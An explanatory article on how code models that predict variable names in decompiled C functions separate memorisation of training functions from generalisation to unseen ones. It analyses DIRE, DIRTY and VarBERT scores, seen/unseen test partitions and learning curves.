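# Memorisation and generalisation in code models tested on unseen functions

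## What does a model do when it names the variables in decompiled code?

A code model is a machine-learning model that has learned from large amounts of program code to do a task such as completing code, finding bugs in it or translating it. Researchers usually train such a model on one part of a collection and test it on the rest. This is risky with code because the same functions appear in different projects, so the test part often contains functions that are also in the training part. A high score may then mean that the model has learned something general about how programmers write, or that it is reproducing memorised answers. The difference matters to anyone who wants to use the model on new code.

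Researchers have studied this problem in most detail for name recovery, the task of predicting a developer's original variable names from the compiled program alone. Analysts who study malware or look for flaws in commercial software usually have nothing else to work from. The task also suits machine learning. In *A Systematic Survey of Decompilation*, Shimane, Yoda and colleagues (2026) counted 42 studies on recovering names and other symbols. Thirty of them trained a model to do it, more than at any other stage of decompilation.

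### What compiling discards

A compiler translates source code into machine instructions. The processor finds a variable by its location, either a register or a position in memory, and does not need its name. So the compiler replaces `count` with something like "the four bytes at this offset" and discards the name. Pal, Bajaj and colleagues explain in *Len or index or count, anything but v1* that the compiler discards comments and most type information for the same reason.

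A model that names variables in decompiled code guesses what a programmer would probably have written. It has to base the guess on other code, because the compiled file doesn't contain the original names. *DIRE* (Lacomis, Yin and colleagues, 2019), the starting point for much of the later work, gives two short loops in C as an example. A `for` loop that adds a counter `i` to a total `z` compiles to the same instructions as a `while` loop that adds a counter `n` to a total `x`, and nobody can work out from those instructions which loop the programmer wrote. *Augmenting Decompiler Output with Learned Variable Names and Types* (Chen, Lacomis and colleagues, 2021) calls names "technically impossible to recover", so the term "recovery" slightly overstates what a model does.

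A decompiler turns a compiled program back into C-like code. Two of the best known are Hex-Rays, which is commercial, and Ghidra, which is open source. They reconstruct much of the code, including loops, conditions and simple types, but usually give variables placeholder names, such as `v1` in Hex-Rays or `iVar1` in Ghidra, where the `i` marks a signed integer. Sometimes a built-in rule chooses a slightly more informative name. *Unleashing the Power of Generative Model in Recovering Variable Names* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the decompiler named two variables `s` and `n` because of the library functions that use them. The developer had called them `packet` and `ip_hdrlen`.

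### Making the training pairs

To learn the task, a model needs a great many decompiled functions labelled with the correct names. A compiler can supply these names with little human effort, whereas in other fields people often have to label examples by hand. With the right option (`-g` in the common compilers GCC and Clang), the compiler writes debug information, which links locations in the compiled program to the names and types in the source. Malware authors and commercial vendors typically leave this information out, as Dramko, Lacomis and colleagues (2022) note in *DIRE and its Data*, but anyone can produce training examples by compiling open-source code with the option switched on.

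Lacomis and colleagues collected C projects from GitHub, changed their build scripts to keep debug information, and put each resulting binary through four steps. (A binary is a compiled file: a whole program, a library or a single object file, which is the compiled form of one source file.)

1. Decompile the binary with its debug information. The output contains the developer's names.
2. Strip the debug information and decompile again. The output now contains placeholder names, as it would for an analyst.
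3. Match each placeholder name to the developer's name for the same variable.
4. Store the function with its placeholder names as the model's input, and the developer's names as the right answers.

The third step is difficult because decompilers use debug information for more than names, so the two outputs can differ in structure. In the example of the two loops, the decompiler returns a `while` loop from the stripped file and a `for` loop from the file with debug information. An earlier method used rules of thumb to align the two versions and matched only 72.8% of the names correctly.

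The machine instructions are the same in both runs, so the method matches variables by comparing the sets of addresses of the instructions that use them. In the loop, `v1` and `i` both appear at addresses 492, 49E, 4A1 and 4A5, so `v1` is `i`. The placeholder `v2` and the name `z` both appear only at 49E, so `v2` is `z`. The method compares whole sets because a single address can belong to more than one variable. The instruction at 49E, for example, adds one variable to the other.

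Some variables in decompiled code have no counterpart in the original source. For example, a decompiler commonly turns `return (x + 5);` into code with an extra variable that holds the sum, which no developer named. The median function in the collection had five variables, three of them with developer-given names, and Lacomis and colleagues score the model only on variables with such names. They began with 3,195,962 functions from 164,632 binaries. After dropping the functions with nothing to rename and, for practical reasons, the very large ones, they had 1,259,935 left.

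Later data sets follow the same principle but use different matching methods, and matching sometimes fails. Pal and colleagues delete the type information before decompiling, so that debug information no longer changes the structure of the output. *REBENCH* (Won, Ma and Jin, 2026) records which named variable occupies each byte of the stack, the memory area where a function keeps its local variables.

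### The models

DIRE, which Lacomis and colleagues trained on these pairs, uses three neural networks. A recurrent network processes the decompiled function token by token, forwards and backwards. A graph network processes the function's syntax tree, the nested structure of its statements and expressions, and links all mentions of the same variable. The third network turns their combined output into a name piece by piece, such as `dest` and then `Addr`. From 2021 on, researchers moved to transformers, the architecture behind current language models, which relates all the tokens of an input to one another directly. *DIRECT*, by Nitin, Saieva and colleagues (2021), and the work of Chen and colleagues introduced early transformers for this task. Pal and colleagues trained their transformer, VarBERT, first on 5.2 million functions of ordinary source code and then on decompiled code. It picks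 every name from a fixed list. The newer GenNM, by Xu and colleagues, starts from existing language models for code with 2 to 34 billion parameters and trains them further on decompiled functions. It assembles names from fragments, so it can produce `ip_hdrlen`, a name that never occurs in the decompiled functions used to tune it. Other current systems, including *Decaf* (2026), use a language model to rewrite the decompiler's whole output, names included.

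### Memorisation, generalisation and repeated code

A stripped binary contains no variable names, so every correct prediction depends in some way on the training data. The question is how much of a function the model must have seen before. A model memorises when it gives the right name because its training set contained the same function with that name attached. It generalises when it gives the right name in a function absent from its training set, based on how the code uses the variable. For example, if many training programs pass a variable called `filename` to the function that opens files, the model can learn to give that name to a variable used the same way in new code.

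The border between memorisation and generalisation is not sharp. A five-line idiom may recur word for word in functions that otherwise have nothing in common, and a model that has stored the idiom with its names is doing some of both. The definitions separate them at the level of the whole function, which is a workable convention.

Pal and colleagues see little value in naming the variables of functions from the training set, because analysts can already make signatures that recognise known library functions and supply their names. Lacomis and colleagues had already argued that a test that includes known libraries is realistic, because real programs contain them. That is a fair defence of a score meant to predict how often an analyst will see a correct name, but not of one meant to show how the model copes with new code.

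Memorisation and generalisation both depend on repetition, which is common in code. Programmers write similar lines and choose similar names in similar situations, and no model could generalise if they didn't. Gabel and Su, cited in *Git History Is a Pangenome* (Chopra, 2026), found that code is largely redundant in stretches of one to seven lines.

Whole functions can repeat because two programs build the same library into their binaries, which Lacomis and colleagues name as a common cause of duplicates. Developers also copy files from other open-source projects instead of relying on a library through a package manager, which generally keeps the library's code outside the project. The copies may then change independently of the originals. *Beyond Dependencies* (Jahanshahi, Reid and Mockus, 2024) found such copying to be common, and the true extent is probably much higher because the method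 tracks only identical versions of whole files. A study of 4.5 million GitHub projects, summarised in *On Inter-dataset Code Duplication and Data Leakage in Large Language Models* (2024), found that 70% of the code consisted of clones of earlier files. That study covered languages other than C, so the exact figure may not carry over to decompiled C programs.

Forks and successive releases add more duplicates. Dramko and colleagues found many duplicate projects on GitHub, often slightly different versions of the same project. A check for identical binaries misses these because a small edit is enough to make two binaries differ, even when most of their functions stay the same. Chopra found that nine in ten tokens in a changed file were already there before the change. A data set with two releases of one project therefore contains many of its functions twice.

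### Scoring a predicted name

The usual measure is exact-match accuracy, the percentage of variables whose predicted name is identical to the developer's. It is strict. A developer who wrote `filename` might as happily have written `file_name` or `fname`, and exact match counts both as plain errors. Lacomis and colleagues therefore also report the character error rate:

character error rate = edit distance between predicted and original name ÷ length of the original name

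The edit distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one name into the other. Dividing it by the length of the developer's name gives the character error rate, where lower is better. In one test function, the developer had written `filename` and the graph network on its own predicted `fname`. Correcting this takes three insertions (`i`, `l`, `e`), and `filename` has eight characters, so the error rate is 3/8, or 37.5%. The rate can exceed 100%. If the model predicts `size` for a variable called `n`, the correction takes four edits against a length of one, so the rate is 400%.

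The character error rate measures similarity in spelling, not meaning. Won and colleagues give the example of predicting `compute` for `calculate`, which has a character error rate of 56% even though the two words mean the same thing. They also cite a finding by Feitelson and colleagues that two developers who independently name the same function agree only 6.9% of the time. Local variables are easier to match, since so many loop counters are called `i`. Even so, if a model matches developers far more often than they match each other, the original names may have been in its training data.

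### Was `fd` recalled or inferred?

A small function in the paper by Lacomis and colleagues, `file_mmap`, shows the difficulty well. It wraps `mmap`, a Unix system call that makes a file's contents available as a region of memory. It takes two integers, passes them to `mmap`, and stores the result. If the call fails, the function prints an error and exits.

| Variable | Use in the function | DIRE's name | Developer's name | Character error rate |
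|---|---|---|---|---|
| `V1` | fifth argument of `mmap` | `fd` | `fd` | 0% |
| `V2` | second argument of `mmap` | `size` | `size` | 0% |
| `V3` | result of `mmap` | `buf` | `ret` | 100% |

Exact-match accuracy on this function is two out of three. The name marked wrong, `buf` (for buffer), describes the variable better than the original name, `ret` (for return value), because the variable holds the result of `mmap`, which is a pointer to memory that a program can read or write.

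A model could infer the name `fd`, short for file descriptor, the number by which a Unix program refers to an open file. The fifth argument of `mmap` is a file descriptor, and C programmers habitually call file descriptors `fd`. The function's name, `file_mmap`, is another clue, and it is part of DIRE's input. But `file_mmap` is also the sort of small helper that people copy from project to project. If the training set contained it, the model could have reproduced the stored name without using these clues. The output would be `fd` either way. In *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code*, Asjad (2026) describes the same problem with a language model that restored the name `n` to the parameter of a recursive Fibonacci function, and points out that no aggregate score can show whether such a name was inferred or recalled.

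The model named the third variable `buf`, but if it had been reproducing this function from memory, it should have produced `ret`. This is only weak evidence that the model inferred the name, because the training set might contain another copy of the function in which the variable is called `buf`.

Another approach is to scramble the input and check whether the names get worse. Asjad had a language model name the variables in 20 functions too new for any training set, then repeated the test after replacing each occurrence of each placeholder name at random, so that nobody could follow a variable from one line to the next. The names were better than chance, and scrambling changed the gain by only 0.001, with a 95% interval from −0.026 to 0.026. The model cannot have memorised these functions, but its names did not measurably depend on tracing variables through the code. They may have come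 from the operations that the scrambling left in place, or from a general expectation of what short C functions contain. In `file_mmap`, for example, the single call to `mmap` may be enough for a model to name the variables. With 20 functions the experiment could have missed a modest effect, but it is a reason not to assume that models infer names through careful analysis.

The most direct test would be to retrain the model without `file_mmap` and see whether it still predicts `fd`, but doing that for every function in a test set would take too much compute. Searching the training set for the function takes far less, but it is conclusive only if the function's body is absent, in which case the model cannot have recalled `fd` from it. If the body is present, the model might have predicted `fd` even without training on it.

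## How does sorting test functions into seen and unseen separate memorisation from generalisation?

Searching the training set for `file_mmap` can show only whether that one function was seen in training. Lacomis and colleagues searched for every function in their test set, then scored DIRE separately on the functions they found and the ones they did not. Over the whole test set, DIRE gave 74.3% of variables exactly the developer's name. It got 85.5% right in functions with a copy in the training set and 35.3% right in the rest.

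### How the partition works

The method adds one step, the third below, to an ordinary evaluation.

1. Divide the binaries at random into a training set (80%), a development set for choosing settings (10%) and a test set (10%). All the functions of a binary stay together.
2. Train the model on the training set.
3. Search the training set for the body of each test function. A function is seen if its whole body matches that of at least one training function, and unseen if it matches none.
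4. Run the model on the whole test set and work out its accuracy for each group.

Lacomis and colleagues sorted their test functions this way, using a dataset of 1,259,935 functions. After removing identical binaries, they put all the functions from each binary in the same set, so that names peculiar to one program would not appear in both training and test data. Even so, Pal and colleagues later found that 99,317 of the 124,179 test functions were also in the training set. That leaves about 25,000 unseen functions, which is enough for a stable percentage.

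The search requires only one trained model, so a difference between the scores on seen and unseen functions cannot be due to different settings or a lucky training run. It can still be due to the functions themselves, because nobody assigned them to the two groups at random, and the functions that people copy may be easier to name than others.

### Reading the two scores

| DIRE | All functions | Seen | Unseen |
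|---|---|---|---|
| Exact-match accuracy | 74.3% | 85.5% | 35.3% |
| Character error rate | 28.3% | 16.1% | 67.2% |

The unseen score is easier to interpret because DIRE cannot have recalled these functions whole. It still produced more than a third of the developers' variable names exactly, which is good evidence that it had learned something about how programmers name things. It may have recalled shorter fragments, as the previous section explained, but it would still have had to recognise them in a new setting.

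The character error rate gives some idea of how far off the wrong names are. Correct names add nothing to it, so if 64.7% of the names are wrong and the average over all names is 67.2%, a wrong name needs, on average, about as many edits as the developer's name has characters. The wrong names are mostly different words rather than near-spellings.

DIRE's score on seen functions reflects both memorisation and generalisation, because it would have got some of these names right without having trained on the function. It also got 14.5% of the names wrong even though the function was in its training data. The score on unseen functions measures generalisation fairly directly, but memorisation can only be estimated by subtracting that score from the seen score, which leaves a gap of 50.2 points. The gap equals the benefit of having trained on a function if seen and unseen functions are equally hard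 to name, but overstates it if the seen ones are easier.

### How much of the overall score comes from seen functions?

The overall accuracy is an average of the two group scores, weighted by how many variables each group has. Lacomis and colleagues did not publish the weights in 2019, but anyone can work them out. Let *s* be the seen share, the fraction of test variables that lie in seen functions. Then:

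85.5*s* + 35.3(1 − *s*) = 74.3

50.2*s* = 39.0

*s* ≈ 0.777

We can check the seen share using any other model tested on the same split, which should give the same value because the share depends on the data and not on the model. The 2019 paper includes two cut-down versions of DIRE. The version with only the token-reading network scored 72.9% overall, 84.3% on seen functions and 33.5% on unseen ones, which gives a seen share of 77.6%. The version with only the graph network scored 64.6%, 75.7% and 26.3%, which gives 77.5%. Dramko and colleagues published the actual share, 77.6%, in 2022.

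About 66.4 of the 74.3 points come from seen functions and 7.9 from unseen ones, so roughly nine in ten of DIRE's correct names were in functions it had trained on.

The same equation gives the overall score for test sets with more or fewer familiar functions. The model and its accuracy within each group are the same in every row below.

| Seen share | DIRE's overall accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0% | 35.3% |
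| 25% | 47.9% |
| 50% | 60.4% |
| 77.6% (actual) | 74.3% |
| 90% | 80.5% |
| 100% | 85.5% |

Overall accuracy rises by five points for every ten-point increase in the share of test functions that are seen. A five-point gain from a better network would be publishable, but a slightly more repetitive test set would raise the score by the same amount.

### A case where the overall score misleads

This problem occurs in practice. Dramko and colleagues studied whether code from popular projects makes better training data. They measured popularity by GitHub stars, which users give to projects they like. They used two corpora of about 2.7 million functions each, one from projects with at least 50 stars and the other from projects with none. They trained a copy of DIRE on each corpus and tested each copy on both corpora.

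| Training data | Test data | Seen share | Overall accuracy | Seen | Unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular | Popular | 71.4% | 62.8% | 74.5% | 33.6% |
| Popular | No stars | 44.3% | 50.9% | 68.7% | 36.6% |
| No stars | No stars | 80.3% | 73.5% | 81.9% | 39.6% |
| No stars | Popular | 30.0% | 31.8% | 69.6% | 15.6% |

The overall accuracy of the model trained on popular code falls by 11.9 points when it moves to projects without stars, mainly because the new test set contains far fewer functions from the training data. That fall alone would suggest that the model copes badly with unfamiliar projects, even though its accuracy on unseen functions rises by three points. If the share of seen functions had stayed at 71.4%, the overall score would have been 59.5%, a fall of only 3.3 points.

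The model trained on projects without stars does generalise worse to popular code, where its accuracy on unseen functions drops from 39.6% to 15.6%. Its overall accuracy drops from 73.5% to 31.8%, but this overstates the problem, because it would have fallen only to 59.0% if the share of seen functions had stayed at 80.3%.

Dramko and colleagues saw the difficulty and compared the groups separately. They concluded that popular code trains a model that generalises better, which they attributed to the more varied variable names in popular code. The table supports their conclusion, but the two models' unseen scores on the popular test set (33.6% and 15.6%) come from different collections of functions. This is because which functions are unseen depends on the model's training set. Unseen functions contain 28.6% of the test variables for the model trained on popular code and 70% for the other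 model. A stricter comparison would use only functions that neither model had trained on.

### A dictionary does better on seen functions

If a test function is already in the training set, looking up its variable names is much simpler than predicting them with a neural network. Dramko and colleagues describe a baseline that does this. It stores every training function in a dictionary, with the decompiled code (in a standardised form) as the key and the developer's names as the entry. If a test function is in the dictionary, the program returns the stored names; otherwise, it runs DIRE.

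This combination reaches 85.5% overall, against 74.3% for DIRE alone. (By coincidence, 85.5% is also DIRE's own accuracy on seen functions.) DIRE still handles the unseen functions, so their score stays at 35.3%, and one can solve for the dictionary's accuracy *d* on the seen ones:

0.776*d* + 0.224 × 35.3 = 85.5

*d* ≈ 100%

A perfect score is a little surprising, because code with different names can compile to the same instructions, as the two loops in the previous section did. A dictionary that returns one set of names will be wrong about the other. Such conflicts may be rare in practice, because most repeated functions are copies of the same source. The 85.5% may also have been calculated rather than measured, since it is exactly the result of assuming that the lookup never fails. The true figure would then be somewhat lower, but only a much lower figure would change the conclusion.

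DIRE adds almost nothing on seen functions, where it works as an imperfect copy of its training data. It gets 85.5% of names right there, while a plain dictionary lookup, which is the right baseline for these functions, gets about 100%. Dramko and colleagues point out that the dictionary has to be stored and loaded alongside the model, and they suggest a smaller one that holds only common library functions. Using a neural network instead of the dictionary would save some storage, but that is a modest benefit and not the reason such models were built.

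The 2022 paper repeats the overall result of 74.3% but now calls it a "best case scenario", because the training and test sets share functions.

### DIRTY and the same partition

Chen and colleagues used the partition again in 2021 for DIRTY, a transformer model that predicts the types of variables as well as their names. They built a new data set from 75,656 binaries, again kept each binary whole, and trained both DIRTY and DIRE on it. They also compared the two models on DIRE's original data.

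| Data set | Model | Names, overall | Names, unseen functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIRE's | DIRE | 72.8% | 33.5% |
| DIRE's | DIRTY | 81.4% | 42.8% |
| DIRTY's | DIRE | 57.5% | 31.8% |
| DIRTY's | DIRTY | 66.4% | 36.9% |

(DIRE's scores on its own data are slightly below those in the original paper.)

DIRTY is the better model in every comparison here, but its score in the abstract of the 2021 paper (66.4%) is lower than DIRE's in the abstract of the 2019 paper (74.3%) because the 2021 data set is less repetitive. Both models lose about 15 points overall when they move to the new data set, but on unseen functions DIRE loses 1.7 points and DIRTY 5.9.

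DIRTY's results for types allow an estimate of how much less repetitive its data is than DIRE's. DIRTY predicted 75.8% of types correctly overall, 89.9% in seen functions and 56.4% in unseen ones. The same equation as before gives a seen share of about 58%, compared with 77.6% in DIRE's data.

The two seen shares also let us estimate where DIRTY's improvement over DIRE came from. On DIRE's data, DIRTY leads by 8.6 points overall. It leads by 9.3 points on unseen functions, but these hold only 22.4% of the variables, so they contribute 2.1 points to the overall lead. The other 6.5 come from seen functions. On DIRTY's own data, the overall lead is 8.9 points and the lead on unseen functions is 5.1. If the 58% seen share also holds for names, and not only for types, unseen functions again contribute about 2.1 points. On both datasets, about three quarters of the overall gain came from functions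 where a dictionary would have beaten both models. The gain on unseen functions is real and worth having, but it accounts for a small part of the improvement reported in the abstract.

The partition can also show which parts of a model help it generalise. DIRTY has a component that reads how the decompiler laid out each variable in memory: where it is stored, how large it is and where its parts begin. Chen and colleagues removed this component and measured the accuracy on types again. The component had added 1.5 points on seen functions (from 88.4% to 89.9%) and 6.5 points on unseen functions (from 49.9% to 56.4%). This makes sense, because a model that has memorised a function gains little from information about its variables. The overall gain of 3.6 points is about half the gain on unseen functions, so it understates how much the component helps with new code.

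Hex-Rays guesses types by analysing the program, so its guesses do not depend on whether a function appeared in training data. They were right 39.0% of the time in seen functions and 36.4% in unseen ones. The two groups are therefore almost equally hard for Hex-Rays, which suggests that most of DIRTY's 33.5-point gap in type accuracy comes from having trained on the seen functions. The groups may not be equally hard for predicting names, or for a method accurate enough to benefit from easy cases.

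### Should seen functions count?

Accuracy is much lower on unseen functions, and nobody in this debate denies it. Lacomis and colleagues published scores for both seen and unseen functions in the first paper. Researchers disagree about which score measures how good the model is.

Lacomis and colleagues defend including known libraries as realistic, and Pal and colleagues reply that signature tools already recognise them. Chen and colleagues make the same defence and describe their seen functions as mainly library functions. Pal and colleagues argue that DIRE's 74.3% measures only "how well DIRE identifies functions that were known to their model during training". In their own experiments, they removed every repeated function before dividing the data, which left no seen group.

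The first half of the defence is sound, because analysts do meet a lot of library code. According to *IDA F.L.I.R.T. Technology*, Hex-Rays' account of its own signature tool, the best known of its kind, library functions make up half of a real program on average. The figure dates from the days of DOS and OS/2, but nothing suggests that programmers have stopped using libraries.

The test sets do not reproduce this situation. Library code normally enters a program when the build process links its object files together, but Pal and colleagues found that over 90% of the "binaries" in DIRE's raw data were unlinked object files. Most of the repetition must have another source, and they found a likely one in the list of projects behind DIRTY's data, where 379 GitHub users had a repository called "linux". Some seen functions will still be library code that developers copied into their projects, but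 the seen share of 77.6% mostly reflects how often people upload the same code to GitHub. It is therefore a poor estimate of how much familiar code an analyst will find in a program, and the overall score of 74.3% depends on it.

The signature tool is FLIRT, part of the analysis program IDA. It stores the first 32 bytes of each library function as a pattern, with gaps for bytes that vary from program to program, such as the addresses of other functions. If several functions share a pattern, it compares a checksum of the bytes that follow and, if necessary, the names of the functions they call. When it finds a match, it labels the function.

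FLIRT names library functions but not their local variables, although Pal and colleagues write that signatures of this kind let users recognise both function and variable names. Hex-Rays states that FLIRT assigns a function its name and perhaps a comment, and does not aim to provide information about the arguments. Hex-Rays' *Overview* lists the additions in a newer version as more library functions and the library's global data, tables and strings, but not local variables. An analyst who uses FLIRT will learn that a function is `strlwr` but still see `v1` inside it.

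This hardly matters for most purposes. Someone who knows that a function is `strlwr`, which converts a string to lower case, can look it up and has no reason to read the decompiled version. Hex-Rays regards time spent identifying library functions as lost, because it teaches the analyst nothing new about the program. If someone does want the variable names, the dictionary of Dramko and colleagues supplies them almost without error. So Pal and colleagues are right that seen functions do not need a neural network, but the dictionary supports this better than FLIRT does.

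Signatures often fail, which is a possible argument for using the overall score. Hex-Rays calls perfect recognition theoretically impossible. FLIRT needs separate signatures for each compiler, struggles with very short functions, and leaves a function unidentified rather than risk mislabelling it. A model could be very helpful with a familiar function that a different compiler has turned into slightly different code. But accuracy on seen functions does not measure this ability, because a function counts as seen only if its decompiled body matches a training function in full, the one case where a lookup cannot miss. If the compiler's changes show up in the decompiled code, the function counts as unseen.

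### Which score for which user?

An analyst who runs DIRE alone on a program built largely from open-source code will see correct names in both seen and unseen functions, so an overall score is the relevant one. That score may differ from 74.3%. If half of the program's variables are in functions from DIRE's training set, the equation gives about 60%. Putting a dictionary of known functions in front of the model raises the score to about 68% without improving the model itself.

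An analyst with a new piece of malware mainly cares about the code its author wrote, and the best available figure for that code is 35.3%. Even this may be too high, because Lacomis and colleagues didn't test optimised or deliberately obfuscated code, and malware is often both.

The unseen score is also the right one for deciding whether to add a neural network to existing signatures and dictionaries, since the network only helps with functions that those tools don't recognise. Researchers also need it to compare how well two models generalise, with both trained and tested on the same data. On DIRE's data set, DIRTY scores 42.8% on unseen functions and DIRE scores 33.5%.

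## What do the learning curves show as training data grows?

The scores in the previous section come from models trained on all the available data. Lacomis and colleagues also trained DIRE on random samples of 1%, 3%, 10%, 20% and 40% of that data. Plotting accuracy against sample size gives a learning curve. The researchers give exact scores for seen and unseen functions at three sizes.

| Training data | Overall | Seen | Unseen |
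|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 32.2% | 40.0% | 5.3% |
| 3% | 38.4% | 47.2% | 8.6% |
| 100% | 74.3% | 85.5% | 35.3% |

With 40% of the data, overall accuracy was 68.2%, so the remaining 60% added only about six points.

The full training set has about a million functions, so the 1% sample has about 10,000. A model trained on that sample still named two in five variables correctly in seen functions, but only about one in twenty in unseen ones.

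The usual explanation is that some library functions are so widespread that even a small sample contains them. Chen and colleagues explain their own similar curve this way, and describe unseen functions, by contrast, as "open-ended and diverse". If so, a model learns the names in common functions first and needs far more data to handle new code. Lacomis and colleagues conclude from this that someone who only wants to analyse libraries could train a model on much less data.

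### Is the difference growing or shrinking?

In the table, the gap between DIRE's accuracy on seen and unseen functions grew from 34.7 points with 1% of the training data to 50.2 points with all of it. Over the same range, the ratio of seen to unseen accuracy fell from 7.5 to 2.4.

Both trends follow partly from how the ratio and the gap are calculated. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so the ratio of seen to unseen accuracy must fall below 7.5 once unseen accuracy rises past about 13%. With 1% of the data, seen accuracy was only 40%, so the gap between the two could not have been more than 40 points.

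With 1% of the training data, DIRE got 40% of names right in seen functions and 5.3% in unseen ones. The odds of a right answer (the number of right answers divided by the number of wrong ones) were 0.67 for seen functions and 0.056 for unseen ones, so they were about 12 times as high for seen functions.

| Training data | Ratio of accuracies | Gap | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.5 | 34.7 points | 11.9 |
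| 3% | 5.5 | 38.6 points | 9.5 |
| 100% | 2.4 | 50.2 points | 10.8 |

The difference between seen and unseen functions shrinks, grows or stays roughly the same, depending on the measure. The gap in percentage points is probably the most useful measure for an analyst, because it is the number of extra correct names per hundred variables. All three measures are valid, but unseen functions "catch up" only when the comparison uses the ratio.

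### Had the model seen the "seen" functions?

There is a more serious problem with the seen column. The equation from the previous section gives the seen share for each sample. With 1% of the data:

40.0*s* + 5.3(1 − *s*) = 32.2

*s* ≈ 0.775

The same calculation gives 77.2% for the 3% sample and 77.7% for the full data. The seen share hardly changes, although the training set grows a hundredfold.

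A small training sample contains copies of fewer test functions, so the overlap between training and test data should have increased a great deal as the sample grew. Pal and colleagues found only 327,240 distinct functions among the 1,011,054 in DIRE's training set, an average of about three copies each. A function with three copies has roughly a 3% chance of appearing in a 1% sample, and one with a hundred copies has a 63% chance.

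Their counts also set a firm limit. The test functions that occur in the full training set include 46,316 distinct ones. A sample of about 10,000 functions can contain at most 10,000 of these, so at least 36,000 must be missing from it. Each missing function accounts for at least one of the 99,317 seen functions in the test set, so more than a third of the "seen" functions were not in the 1% sample. The true figure is probably much higher, since a random sample contains repeats and many functions that are not in the test set at all. (Dramko and colleagues give the size of the 1% sample as 31,960 functions, but that is 1% of the collection before filtering. Even a sample that large would miss one seen function in seven.)

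The share probably stayed at 77% because Lacomis and colleagues labelled the test functions once, by searching the full training set, and kept those labels for the smaller samples. This is an inference, since they do not say how they labelled the functions, but it is hard to find another explanation. In Dramko and colleagues' comparison of popular and unpopular projects, the share ranged from 30% to 80% as the training and test data changed.

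If the labels were fixed, the 40.0% in the first row averages DIRE's accuracy over functions that were in the training sample and functions that were not, and nobody has published the two scores separately. The usual explanation could still be right. If DIRE got 85.5% of names right in the sampled functions, as it did with the full data, and 5.3% right in the functions left out, the sampled functions would have to contain 43% of the seen group's variables. That is possible if a few library functions make up much of the test set.

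But DIRE may also have done well on seen functions that were missing from its sample, perhaps because they were easier to name or because the sample contained slightly different versions of them. An unseen function has no exact copy in a million functions, so it is likely to be unusual code. With 1% of the data, the comparison is therefore partly between common and rare code. This difference presumably also accounts for some of the 50-point gap with the full training data.

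The unseen column does not have this problem, because a function absent from the full training set is absent from every sample of it. All three models were therefore naming variables in functions they had never seen. The fixed labels also help here, since they keep the group of functions the same, so changes in the score cannot come from changes in the group. The rise from 5.3% to 8.6% to 35.3% is therefore good evidence that DIRE generalises better with more data. The model's design also seems to matter more as the data grows. With 10% of the data or less, DIRE did about as well on unseen functions as either of its two component networks alone, and it did better than both only on larger samples.

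### The curves for DIRTY and VarBERT

Chen and colleagues trained DIRTY on 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its data and measured how often it predicted a variable's type correctly.

| Training data | Overall | Seen | Unseen | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 67.9% | 82.3% | 48.0% | 34.3 points |
| 100% | 75.8% | 89.9% | 56.4% | 33.5 points |

The DIRTY paper points out that the relative gain was much larger for unseen functions (17.5%) than for seen ones, where it works out at 9.2%. In percentage points, the gains were almost equal, at 8.4 for unseen functions and 7.6 for seen ones. The odds ratio between seen and unseen functions grew from 5.0 to 6.9. DIRTY's curve is therefore no better evidence than DIRE's that unseen functions catch up as training data grows.

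The labels look fixed here too, since the seen share is 58% for both sizes. This matters less here because the smallest sample is a fifth of the data rather than a hundredth. A function with three copies in the full training set has about an even chance of having at least one copy in that sample.

Chen and colleagues also note that accuracy drops sharply when the data shrinks from 40% to 20%, and they take this as a reason to collect large data sets. The drop looks sharp partly because of the graph's scale. Going from 20% to 40% doubles the data, while going from 80% to 100% adds only a quarter, so the curve would look steep at the left-hand end even if every doubling raised accuracy by the same amount. Over the whole range, DIRTY gained about 3.6 points on unseen functions per doubling.

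Pal and colleagues avoided the labelling problem because their data has no repeated functions, so every test function is unseen at every training size. VarBERT named 41.11% of variables correctly with 20% of the training data and 54.43% with all of it, a gain of about 5.7 points per doubling. This is the cleanest of the three curves, although functions from the same program could still appear in both the training and test sets. Accuracy was still rising when all the training data was used, and Pal and colleagues conclude that even larger data sets would help.

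The training-data percentages don't count the ordinary source code that VarBERT trained on first. A version without that first stage reached 39.83% with all the decompiled data, slightly less than the full VarBERT achieved with a fifth of it. So a learning curve that counts only one kind of training data can make a model seem to need fewer examples than it does.

The number of functions is also a poor measure of data when many are copies. Pal and colleagues retrained DIRE after removing repeated functions, which cut the training set by two thirds, or some 680,000 functions. It scored 38.29%, compared with 35.3% on unseen functions in the original experiment. The three-point gain may not come from the training data, because they also removed repeats from the test set. But the score did not fall, which suggests that the extra copies had done very little to help DIRE handle new code.

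### More data or more training?

Each point on these learning curves represents a different model that has finished training, so the curves show how much a larger collection of code helps. To plot a curve over training time, researchers would instead test one model repeatedly while it trained on the same data, which would show what a model learns first.

Some of the gain from more data in the learning curves for DIRE and for Pal and colleagues' model may come from longer training. Lacomis and colleagues trained every DIRE model for 60 epochs, or passes through its data, and Pal and colleagues trained theirs for 30. A pass through 1% of the data contains a hundredth as many examples as a pass through all of it, so the DIRE model with the least data also got far less training. It trained for 1.8 hours, against 6.1 hours for the model with 3%. Training the models with less data for as many steps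 as the one with the most would separate the two effects, though those models might then memorise their few examples more thoroughly.

The distinction matters because some of the best-known research on memorisation is about training time. In grokking, a model first gets nearly all its training examples right while doing badly on new ones, and only much later does well on both. The curves for DIRE and DIRTY are not evidence of grokking, since they show each model at only one point in its training.

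### Do models generalise only when their memory is full?

One account of memorisation links it to the amount of training data. A model stores what it has learned in a limited number of adjustable numbers, called parameters, so it can memorise only so much. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured this limit in *How much do language models memorize?* They trained small language models on random strings, which have no general patterns to learn, and calculated how much information about the strings each model stored. The total rose with the size of the data set, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

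Ordinary text also contains general patterns, so they needed a way to leave these out. They define what a model has memorised about a piece of text *x* as a saving in bits:

memorised bits = bits needed to encode *x* using general knowledge − bits needed using general knowledge and the trained model

A second, usually larger model trained on much more text represents general knowledge. A model needs fewer bits to encode a text when it gives that text a higher probability. For example, if the second model gives the name `ret` a probability of 1/16 and the trained model gives it 1/2, they need four bits and one bit respectively to encode it, so the trained model has memorised three bits. A name that anyone familiar with C would guess does not count as memorised, because the trained model needs no fewer bits than the second model to encode it.

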